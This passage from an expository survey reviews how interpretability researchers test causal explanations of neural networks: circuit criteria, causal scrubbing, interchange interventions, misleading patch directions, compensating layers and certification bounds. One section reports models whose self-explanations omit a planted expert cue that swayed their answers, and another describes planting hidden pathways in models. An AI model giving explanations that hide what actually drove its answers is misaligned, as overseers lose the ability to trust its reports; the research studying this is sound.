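Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were in networks built to run a known program, and these behaved as expected. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed two of the three tests, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed one. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to compare years failed all three. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about 50% of those in the year circuit, with little effect.

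Still, the indirect-object circuit reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. It contains parts that matter for the task, but it is not the complete and minimal mechanism that the word "circuit" suggests. A small sample also makes the first two strict tests easier to pass, because a circuit passes them when the data show no significant difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often circuits pass for this reason.

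The results also depend on the method of ablation. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from a similar prompt, disabling the whole model did less damage than disabling the indirect-object circuit alone. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways such experiments often vary, and finds that under more precise tests the circuit is much less faithful than reported. Even the strict definition in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does not specify the kind of ablation. It calls a circuit faithful if researchers can ablate everything outside it without changing the model's performance on the task.

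### Causal scrubbing, step by step

The circuit criteria test which parts matter, but not what each part computes. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test both. In this method, a hypothesis is a simple diagram of the computation and a list of which part of the network carries out each step.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the first number is greater than 3. It is also greater than 3 on (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can replace A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second without changing the answer. The full method makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows:

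1. Choose a random input as the reference.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that the hypothesis includes, choose a random input on which that part's step gives the same result as on the reference.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, choosing a new input for each one.
4. For parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use activations from a random input.
5. Compute the network's output from these mixed activations, and repeat for many references.

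Redwood Research compares the resulting average loss, a measure of error, with the network's normal loss. As a baseline, it uses the loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

One test used a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The researchers first claimed that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Adding a more detailed claim about how the first two heads do this recovered 88% of the performance. Adding one about the third head instead recovered 84%, and adding both recovered 72%. With both, each output combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

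The scrubbed network's score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than a guess that ignores the brackets. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so always giving a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of only 0.57. The percentage is high because the shuffled baseline is far worse still. The network is usually very confident, and shuffling makes many of its confident answers wrong. According to the appendix, the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

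The other test concerned induction, the two-head circuit that continues A B C A B with C. Redwood Research tested a version of the standard account of this circuit in a two-layer language model, on web text where copying was likely to help. The account recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised it to let the second head, which finds the token to copy, match three consecutive tokens instead of one, to let information reach that head by more routes, and to treat three first-layer heads as a special case. These changes raised the figure to 86%. The standard account described the main idea reasonably well but left out much of what made the model's predictions accurate.

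Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that he didn't know what such percentages meant. He would have been inclined to think an explanation that scored 95% was basically correct, but he couldn't say whether the lower scores were good enough to be useful. He now thinks that fully faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach, and that researchers should judge methods by practical results, such as whether an explanation helps them find inputs on which the model fails. Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several very small networks, including one that performs modular arithmetic.

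### Wrong hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing

A wrong hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing because the score is an average, in which errors can cancel out. Suppose a network has a loss of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, and scrubbing swaps the two losses. The average is 2 both times, so the recovered performance is 100%, even though scrubbing changed the network's behavior on both prompts.

Comparing the losses prompt by prompt would reveal this, but if part of a network's behaviour is noise, a good explanation of the main mechanism would score badly for failing to reproduce that noise. The appendix therefore recommends averages. The choice depends on whether the aim is to explain why the network does well overall or what it does on each input.

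Networks can also contain parts that work against the main mechanism. In GPT-2 small, some heads reduce the score of the correct name in the indirect-object task. A hypothesis that leaves them out can overestimate how much the other heads contribute, which hides that something else is missing from the hypothesis.

Another problem is that two hypotheses can compute the same function. "The first or second number is greater than 3" and "the larger of the first two numbers is greater than 3" always give the same answer. If each hypothesis treats the calculation as a single step, both allow the same replacements and get the same score. A researcher can distinguish them only by specifying intermediate steps. The first hypothesis could have one part that checks each number, and the second could have a part that computes the larger number.

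Two properties that always occur together in the data are equally hard to separate. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors and one that responds to men would behave identically on that data, but only one would be evidence that the network infers gender from profession. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish them without examples of female doctors or men with other jobs.

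Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis, choosing whichever details change the scrubbed performance most. This would make it easier to expose a hypothesis that omitted an important mechanism. It would not distinguish between properties that always occur together in the data, and causal scrubbing already requires a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

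### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

Causal scrubbing makes only the replacements that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Interchange interventions can also test changes that should produce a different answer. For example, swapping a partial sum should change the answer from 9 to 14. The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to groups of the network's activations so that changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations.

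Write A(b, s) for the algorithm's output on base input b when one variable takes its value from source input s, and N(b, s) for the network's output after the matching swap. Over the pairs of inputs that a researcher tests,

interchange intervention accuracy = share of pairs for which N(b, s) = A(b, s)

An accuracy of 1 on every possible pair, for every variable, would establish the abstraction for that set of inputs. A lower accuracy needs a baseline, because a wrong hypothesis can sometimes predict the right output. In the network that adds three digits, for example, if the chosen neurons have no effect, a swap leaves the output unchanged. The hypothesis predicts this result whenever the two partial sums are equal, which is true of 6.7% of pairs, so useless neurons would score 0.067.

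If the network only had to output whether the total was at least 14, the same useless neurons would score about 0.61, because many swaps shouldn't change the answer. An accuracy of 0.7 would therefore be fairly good evidence on the first task but weak evidence on the second.

The method also requires researchers to propose which activations match which variables. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong matches may miss a causal structure that is present. A low score can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that the researchers tested the wrong matches.

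### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

If a network uses a mechanism, finding it should help researchers predict when the network will fail. A signal that only accompanies correct answers might stop doing so on unfamiliar inputs, but a variable the answer depends on should remain informative as long as the network keeps using it.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct on tasks that involved manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. For each task, they first used interventions to locate the activations that carried an important variable.

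They then used two methods to predict whether the model's output was correct. The first swapped the located activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as it would if the variable held the right value. The second trained a small classifier on those activations alone. Both methods worked well on inputs like those used to develop them. On unfamiliar kinds of input, they predicted correctness better than signals chosen without regard to their causal role.

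This is some of the best evidence that causal testing is useful in practice, because methods that ignored causal roles had the same chance to succeed. But the approach requires a known mechanism for the task, and researchers have found mechanisms for only a small share of what language models can do. Predicting whether an answer is correct is also easier than predicting what a model will do in general.

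### Testing whether a model's account of itself depends on the real cause

Language models can also explain their own answers, but they produce the explanation in a separate computation. That computation might draw on whatever caused the answer, or it might construct a plausible reason from the answer alone. The explanation's wording can't show which happened, since a model could use a cause without mentioning it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposes testing this by planting a cause and then intervening on the computation that produces the explanation.

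Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small open models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64–68 percentage points. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4–6.4% of cases.

The test then checks whether the computation behind the explanation contains traces of this cue. Each favourable result needs a control that follows the same procedure but removes the information about which cue it was. Eftekharizadeh measures effects on a scale similar to the one used in activation patching. A score of 1 means the intervention changed the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation as much as changing the cue itself would.

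One experiment copied activations from the computation that produced the answer into the one that produced the explanation. This had an effect of 0.194, but copying activations from a prompt in which the expert had chosen a different option had an effect of 0.189. Almost any suitable activations would have changed the prediction by about as much, so the first result is little evidence that the explanation uses information about the cue.

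Another experiment found directions in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B that predicted the expert's choice, explaining 95% of the relevant variation. Removing the component along these directions had an effect of only 0.0028. This was reliably larger than the effect of a random direction matched to the overall spread of the activations, but directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had specified in advance that this control must reproduce clearly less than half.

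None of the first three models passed, but their explanations may still depend on the cue by a route the experiments didn't test. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of the test. In that version, the intervention changed the activations roughly three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other, so its larger effect may be due to the size of the change. The design is also ambiguous because changing the expert's choice changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining. A model could be sensitive to that disagreement without its explanation depending on which option the expert chose.

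## Experiments showing where interventions mislead

An intervention can produce the predicted output for the wrong reason, which makes a false explanation look confirmed. It can also barely change the output even though the altered part matters, which makes a true explanation look false. Researchers have found both problems in ordinary language models, along with checks that catch many cases.

### How a patch can create the effect it measures

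Researchers often patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole neuron or attention head. They copy over only the part of the activations that lies along that direction and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, a is the list of activations to alter, and a′ is the list from the other input, then

patched activations = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

A common way to find the direction v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains v until patching it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

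*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction in a network's activations can pass an intervention test even though the network doesn't normally use it. Suppose a network has two internal values. The first equals the input, x, and later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every input, and later layers multiply it by 2. Copying either value from another input therefore doesn't change the output.

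Now patch along the direction halfway between them, v = (1/√2, 1/√2), copying from input 5 into input 1. The activations (5, 0) and (1, 0) lie 5/√2 and 1/√2 along v. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, in the direction of v:

(1, 0) + (4/√2)(1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)

The second value is now 2, which adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output. The inputs differed in the irrelevant value, and the patch moved half of that difference into the influential one.

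In Makelov and colleagues' version, a third unit copies x to the output, so the network returns its input. The same patch changes the output from 1 to 1 + 4 = 5, just as copying the third unit would. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that v carries the input through the network.

Real networks have plenty of room for such directions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations can't affect anything later in the network. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction probably exists in any MLP layer between two parts of a circuit, even if the layer plays no role in the circuit.

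### Results on names and facts

They tested this on the sentence about John and Mary, where one direction could carry the information about which name comes first. They used DAS to find one such direction among the neurons of an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

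| What the researchers patched | MLP layer: preference removed | MLP layer: wrong name chosen | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations at that point | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The DAS direction without its irrelevant part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The irrelevant part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

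(No direction in the residual stream is irrelevant to every later part, so there "irrelevant" means ignored by the three heads that copy the right name.)

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the effect, whereas the residual-stream direction passed the same check. A null control with random weights in the MLP layer also produced a direction with an even stronger effect. Similarly, a search over many options had helped partly random dictionaries pass a causal editing test.

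In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect vanished when they removed the irrelevant part of the direction or patched the whole layer. This helps explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one layer's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Across a range of middle layers, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, which also fails without its irrelevant part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored the fact.

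Their checks are easy enough to run routinely. Researchers can patch the direction again without its irrelevant part and compare the result with a patch of the whole component. They can also search for the direction in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regarded the cases described that way as discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons. They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a correct direction will usually have an irrelevant part, and removing that part can make a true explanation fail.

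They demonstrated this on the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the input. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of the third unit's direction that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction retains only 20% of its effect.

That figure depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues stretch the remaining part to length 1 before patching, but the reply's calculation omits this step. With stretching, the correct direction (the third unit) retains its whole effect, contrary to a footnote in the reply. The misleading direction does too, because both reduce to (0, 2, 1). Without stretching, the misleading direction retains 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. The check therefore can't identify the correct direction in this network on either scale,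 which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer can affect later layers in 768 dimensions and the two trained directions gave very different results.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in the toy network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the axes makes the misleading direction look like the correct one. They also consider whether the GPT-2 result arises because the MLP layer contains two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and the patch separates them. They find this unlikely as a general explanation because the effects would have to cancel almost perfectly in many layers, and because such directions appear even in the null control, where the layer has learned nothing.

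Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the share of preference removed can be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, it removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. But GPT-2 typically favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, so removing half of its preference is a substantial change. Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction may therefore do nothing more general than make the model return the other answer.

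When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, patching changed the answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP layer, close to the original results. Both groups therefore agree that the residual stream carries the order of the names, that the MLP layer contributes little, and that directions with a large irrelevant part are common in MLP layers. Under either view, an experiment can establish that patching a direction changes the answer, but showing that the network normally uses that direction requires further evidence.

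### Activations that no input produces

Every input to the toy network gives activations of the form (x, 0, x). The misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), and the correct intervention, which copies the third unit, produces (1, 0, 5). No input can produce either set of activations.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why interventions so often produce activations outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. The paper proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes. It also reports measurements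 in real models for DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and patches along the average difference between two groups of inputs. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Some interventions go much further. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

Unnatural activations are harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but harmful if they activate a normally silent pathway or change a behaviour that nobody is measuring. Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss of distributed alignment search (DAS) that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced divergence from natural activations without making the patches less accurate. They present it as a first step because it reduces harmless and harmful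 divergence alike.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an unnatural activation could trigger them. After each successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the patch had worked through the wrong mechanism.

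Distance from the nearest natural activation, the obvious warning sign, did not reliably identify patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more unnatural than a genuine one with probability between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On a second task, about singular and plural verbs, this probability never exceeded 0.62. These results are a reason for caution about tools such as *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that flags patched activations by their distance from the usual distribution, although it measures distance differently. The library then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is large, which would also mislabel many correct interventions.

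Liu and Chen propose looking at later layers instead. Their method reruns the patched network while keeping every later neuron within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but the method was designed to detect this. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in most of these cases.

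They also found that DAS readily uses hidden pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers lowered this share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which barred DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information. Ordinary patches therefore seem fairly safe from this failure, though the test would miss pathways that keep every neuron in range.

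### Parts that compensate for each other

Ablation has the opposite weakness: it can make an important part look minor. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and rerun the later layers.

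Ablating a layer should lower the preferred token's score by at least as much as the layer directly adds, because it also deprives later layers of information they might need. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution, which they named the hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that directly adds 10 points to the score would seem to add only about 3.

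The amount by which later layers compensated was also quite predictable from the size of the lost contribution. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit explained 92% of the variation. Because of this compensation, ranking parts by the effect of ablating them could put some of the most important ones near the bottom.

It is unclear why a model would learn to survive damage that it never experiences in use. Researchers studying GPT-2 had earlier suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favor having backups.

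The remedy is to report both the direct and total effects of an ablation. Researchers can isolate the direct effect by holding every later layer at its original value, so that those layers can't compensate for the ablation. The direct effect isn't enough by itself, because early layers had almost no direct effect despite large total effects. Ablating a part together with its suspected backups can show how much their functions overlap.

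Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. A feature in one layer's output may therefore be partly removed by the next layer, so it makes sense to check whether it survives before claiming that the network relies on it. GPT-2, the model in many of the best-known circuit studies, doesn't show this pattern.

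### Averages that hide opposite effects

Most studies of interventions report an average over many prompts. Suppose amplifying a feature raises the score of the intended answer by 2 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40. The average change of +0.8 looks like a modest success, even though the intervention has the opposite of the intended effect on 40% of the prompts. The same kind of cancellation can let a wrong hypothesis pass causal scrubbing.

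*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes two real cases. In one, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the task with John and Mary but was involved only when the repeated name came first. In the other, researchers steered a model's answers to questions about gun rights. The average answer moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of answers moved the opposite way.

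The post recommends reporting the variance of an effect alongside its average, and testing whether a suspected factor, such as the order of the names, explains that variance. It also warns against trying one subgroup after another until a pattern appears. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the subgroups before looking at the results, or by confirming the pattern on new prompts.

### Different interventions, different verdicts

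By 2024, researchers knew that small choices in an experiment could change its conclusion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined the choice of metric and the way researchers corrupt a prompt. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* concluded that a circuit's score depends on the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, because the kind of ablation determines what the circuit has to do. For example, if researchers set everything outside a circuit to its average over sentences like the one about John and Mary, those averages still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. If they use zeros instead, the circuit also has to work out that a name comes next.

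Ratio scores can also be hard to interpret, because a higher score isn't always better. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit in a small Pythia model had a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would match the full model. The circuit preferred one continuation about three and a half times as strongly as the model did, perhaps because it left out parts that reduce this preference.

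*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared two kinds of intervention, each against a random baseline. Both changed the input words rather than internal activations. For each text, an attribution method chose the 20% of tokens it rated most important. The researchers then either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with text from other examples, and measured how much of the model's original confidence remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the method's selection beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

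Switching from deletion to replacement sometimes reversed the verdict on an explanation. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, explanations based on attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than replacement on short texts, but lower ones for most models on long film reviews. The researchers suggest that a long review with most of its words deleted no longer resembles any text the model was trained on.

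In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, explanations tested by deletion did worse than random selections. Raw scores would not have shown this. The win rates also didn't correlate with how well the chosen words matched those that people had marked, which is further evidence that plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both interventions and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. Two interventions can still share a flaw, so agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

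### Error bounds for intervention experiments

Even a well-chosen intervention gives a noisy score if researchers run it on only a few hundred prompts. Researchers also tend to watch the score as results come in, and can stop when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) proposes a statistical procedure to address this. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions their claim covers, and choose how to score each test from 0 to 1. Their claim is about the average score over all those inputs and interventions, which they estimate by sampling.

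If they fix the number of tests, n, in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is ±0.043. But each extra look at the results is another chance to be fooled. To allow for this, the procedure divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ, so the bounds hold wherever the researchers stop. The cost is a wider margin, which after 1,000 tests is ±0.095.

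A second method usually gives a narrower margin. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one pound and bets that the scores will differ from m. After n tests, the gambler has

(1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where Y is each test's score and λ is a stake chosen before seeing it. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20. The procedure therefore rules out every m at which the gambler gets that far. Wrong values fail quickly when the scores vary little, so far fewer tests are needed.

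Asiaee applied both methods to simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The tests swapped internal values between images in both the original and simplified networks, then checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. One version kept the 256 of 512 units whose activity varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, this version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. The betting method certified agreement of at least 90% after 64 tests, compared with 1,141 for the Hoeffding method. When the chance of a swap was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%, and no simplified version reached 90%. A claim that a simplification is "99% faithful" therefore means little without a description of the interventions.

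Some differences between methods were not detectable under the wider bounds. With a 50% chance of swapping, learning to merge units did better than deleting units at random by 3.3 percentage points. This difference was within the Hoeffding margin of ±6.7 points, so it could have been chance by that measure, but it exceeded the betting margin of ±1.6 points. The choice of metric made no detectable difference when the chance of swapping was 20% or less. At 50%, one metric gave a fidelity of 0.674 and another 0.578, a gap too large to be noise.

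Asiaee also tested five circuits for the task with John and Mary, containing between 3 and 13 attention heads. Restoring a circuit's activations recovered an average of 95.9% to 97.2% of the model's normal behaviour, depending on the circuit. After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding margin was about ±7 points, too wide to tell the circuits apart. The betting margin was about ±0.5 points, narrow enough to separate the 7-head circuit from the 13-head one but not to rank the circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads. It took 357 tests to certify that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 95% of normal behaviour.

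The procedure also lets researchers focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so that the average still applies to the original claim. This did not speed up testing in a comparison with five runs per method. Plain random sampling had the lowest median number of tests, both to certify a good simplification and to expose a bad one.

Researchers who test many circuits and report the best one need a further correction, because that circuit's score is probably too high. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted risk of error by the number of circuits tested. With 100 circuits and an overall risk of 5%, the permitted risk for each circuit is 0.05%.

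A certificate covers only the stated average. Asiaee notes it doesn't show that the metric captures the right notion of mechanism, or that the explanation matches the network's causal structure. A direction that works through a normally inactive pathway could receive a high certificate because it does change the output as predicted.

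## Proofs and arguments about how many explanations pass the same tests

Even an explanation that passes every possible intervention test may have rivals that also pass them all. In the earlier adding example, neurons that held two digits separately would pass every test for holding their sum. Suppose a network copies each of three digits into a separate neuron, then adds all three at once. One researcher claims the network adds the first two digits and then the third, with the first two neurons together holding the partial sum. Another claims it adds the last two digits first, with the last two neurons together holding that sum.

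Both claims correctly predict the result of every swap. For instance, if the base input is [1, 3, 5] and the source is [4, 5, 6], copying the last two neurons gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as the second researcher predicts. An algorithm that starts by adding the first and third digits would also score 100%. No swap can distinguish these algorithms because (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), yet the network performs none of their intermediate additions.

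*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. The adding network has no identifiable explanation under the standard of interchange intervention accuracy. More data wouldn't change that, but a stricter standard might. For example, all three algorithms would fail if every neuron had to stand for its own variable.

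### Counting the explanations of a small network

To find out how often this happens in trained networks, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained them on logical functions such as XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in more than one way. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check for "A without B" and "B without A", and return 1 if either holds.

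Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies for finding explanations. In the circuit-first strategy, a researcher finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it. The team ran every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, removing the rest of the network each time. They kept the circuits that made no errors, then looked for logical steps that matched each neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

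In the algorithm-first strategy, a researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took the two XOR algorithms described above and tried to match their steps to every group of neurons. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

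These totals are rough. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and some of the 85 circuits probably differ by only a connection or two. Their test for circuits was also lenient, since it checked only that a circuit works alone. The completeness criterion for the indirect-object circuit tests whether removing parts of the circuit has the same effect on the full network as on the circuit alone, and applying it might eliminate many of the circuits. But the experiments on larger networks left out the densest circuits, so the circuit-first totals for those networks are too low.

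Real networks also compute more than XOR, which might reduce the number of possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logical functions at once did reduce the number, but it stopped falling significantly after about four functions. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so if the full network has any valid circuit, it has at least that many.

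*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 study of Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, found circuits with different parts that did the same job. The method for finding circuits returned different circuits for different inputs, which could make a researcher think that the model had a specialised circuit for each kind of input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a similar instability, in which replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. It proposes guarantees of stability as a further test.

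*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The number of explanations therefore seems to depend on the behaviour being explained as well as the method.

### A proof that almost any algorithm fits

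The adding example matched whole neurons to variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can match directions instead, and researchers could go further. They could pass the activations through any reversible function φ, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then undo the function:

patched activations = φ⁻¹(part of φ(source activations), rest of φ(base activations))

The function φ is called an alignment map. DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, passing the test tells researchers almost nothing about the network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

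- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, as with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place and leave at least one neuron over in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

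Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task has an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Every input produces different activations, so the input can be identified from its activations. The map can therefore convert them into the value of the algorithm's variable and a record of everything else. In the adding example, with the partial sum as the variable, the activations for [1, 3, 5] become "4" and a record of "1, 3, 5". Swapping in the partial sum from [4, 5, 6] gives "9" and "1, 3, 5". No input produces this combination, so the map can be defined to turn it back into activations that make the later layers output 14. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The proof does this for every combination, one layer at a time.

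This argument does not depend on how the network adds, because the map contains the algorithm and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into an output.

The theorem's fifth assumption excludes networks that can't do the task, so Sutter and colleagues studied those with experiments. They used the task with John and Mary and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Among the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. But when φ was a trained, reversible neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly weighted models of every size.

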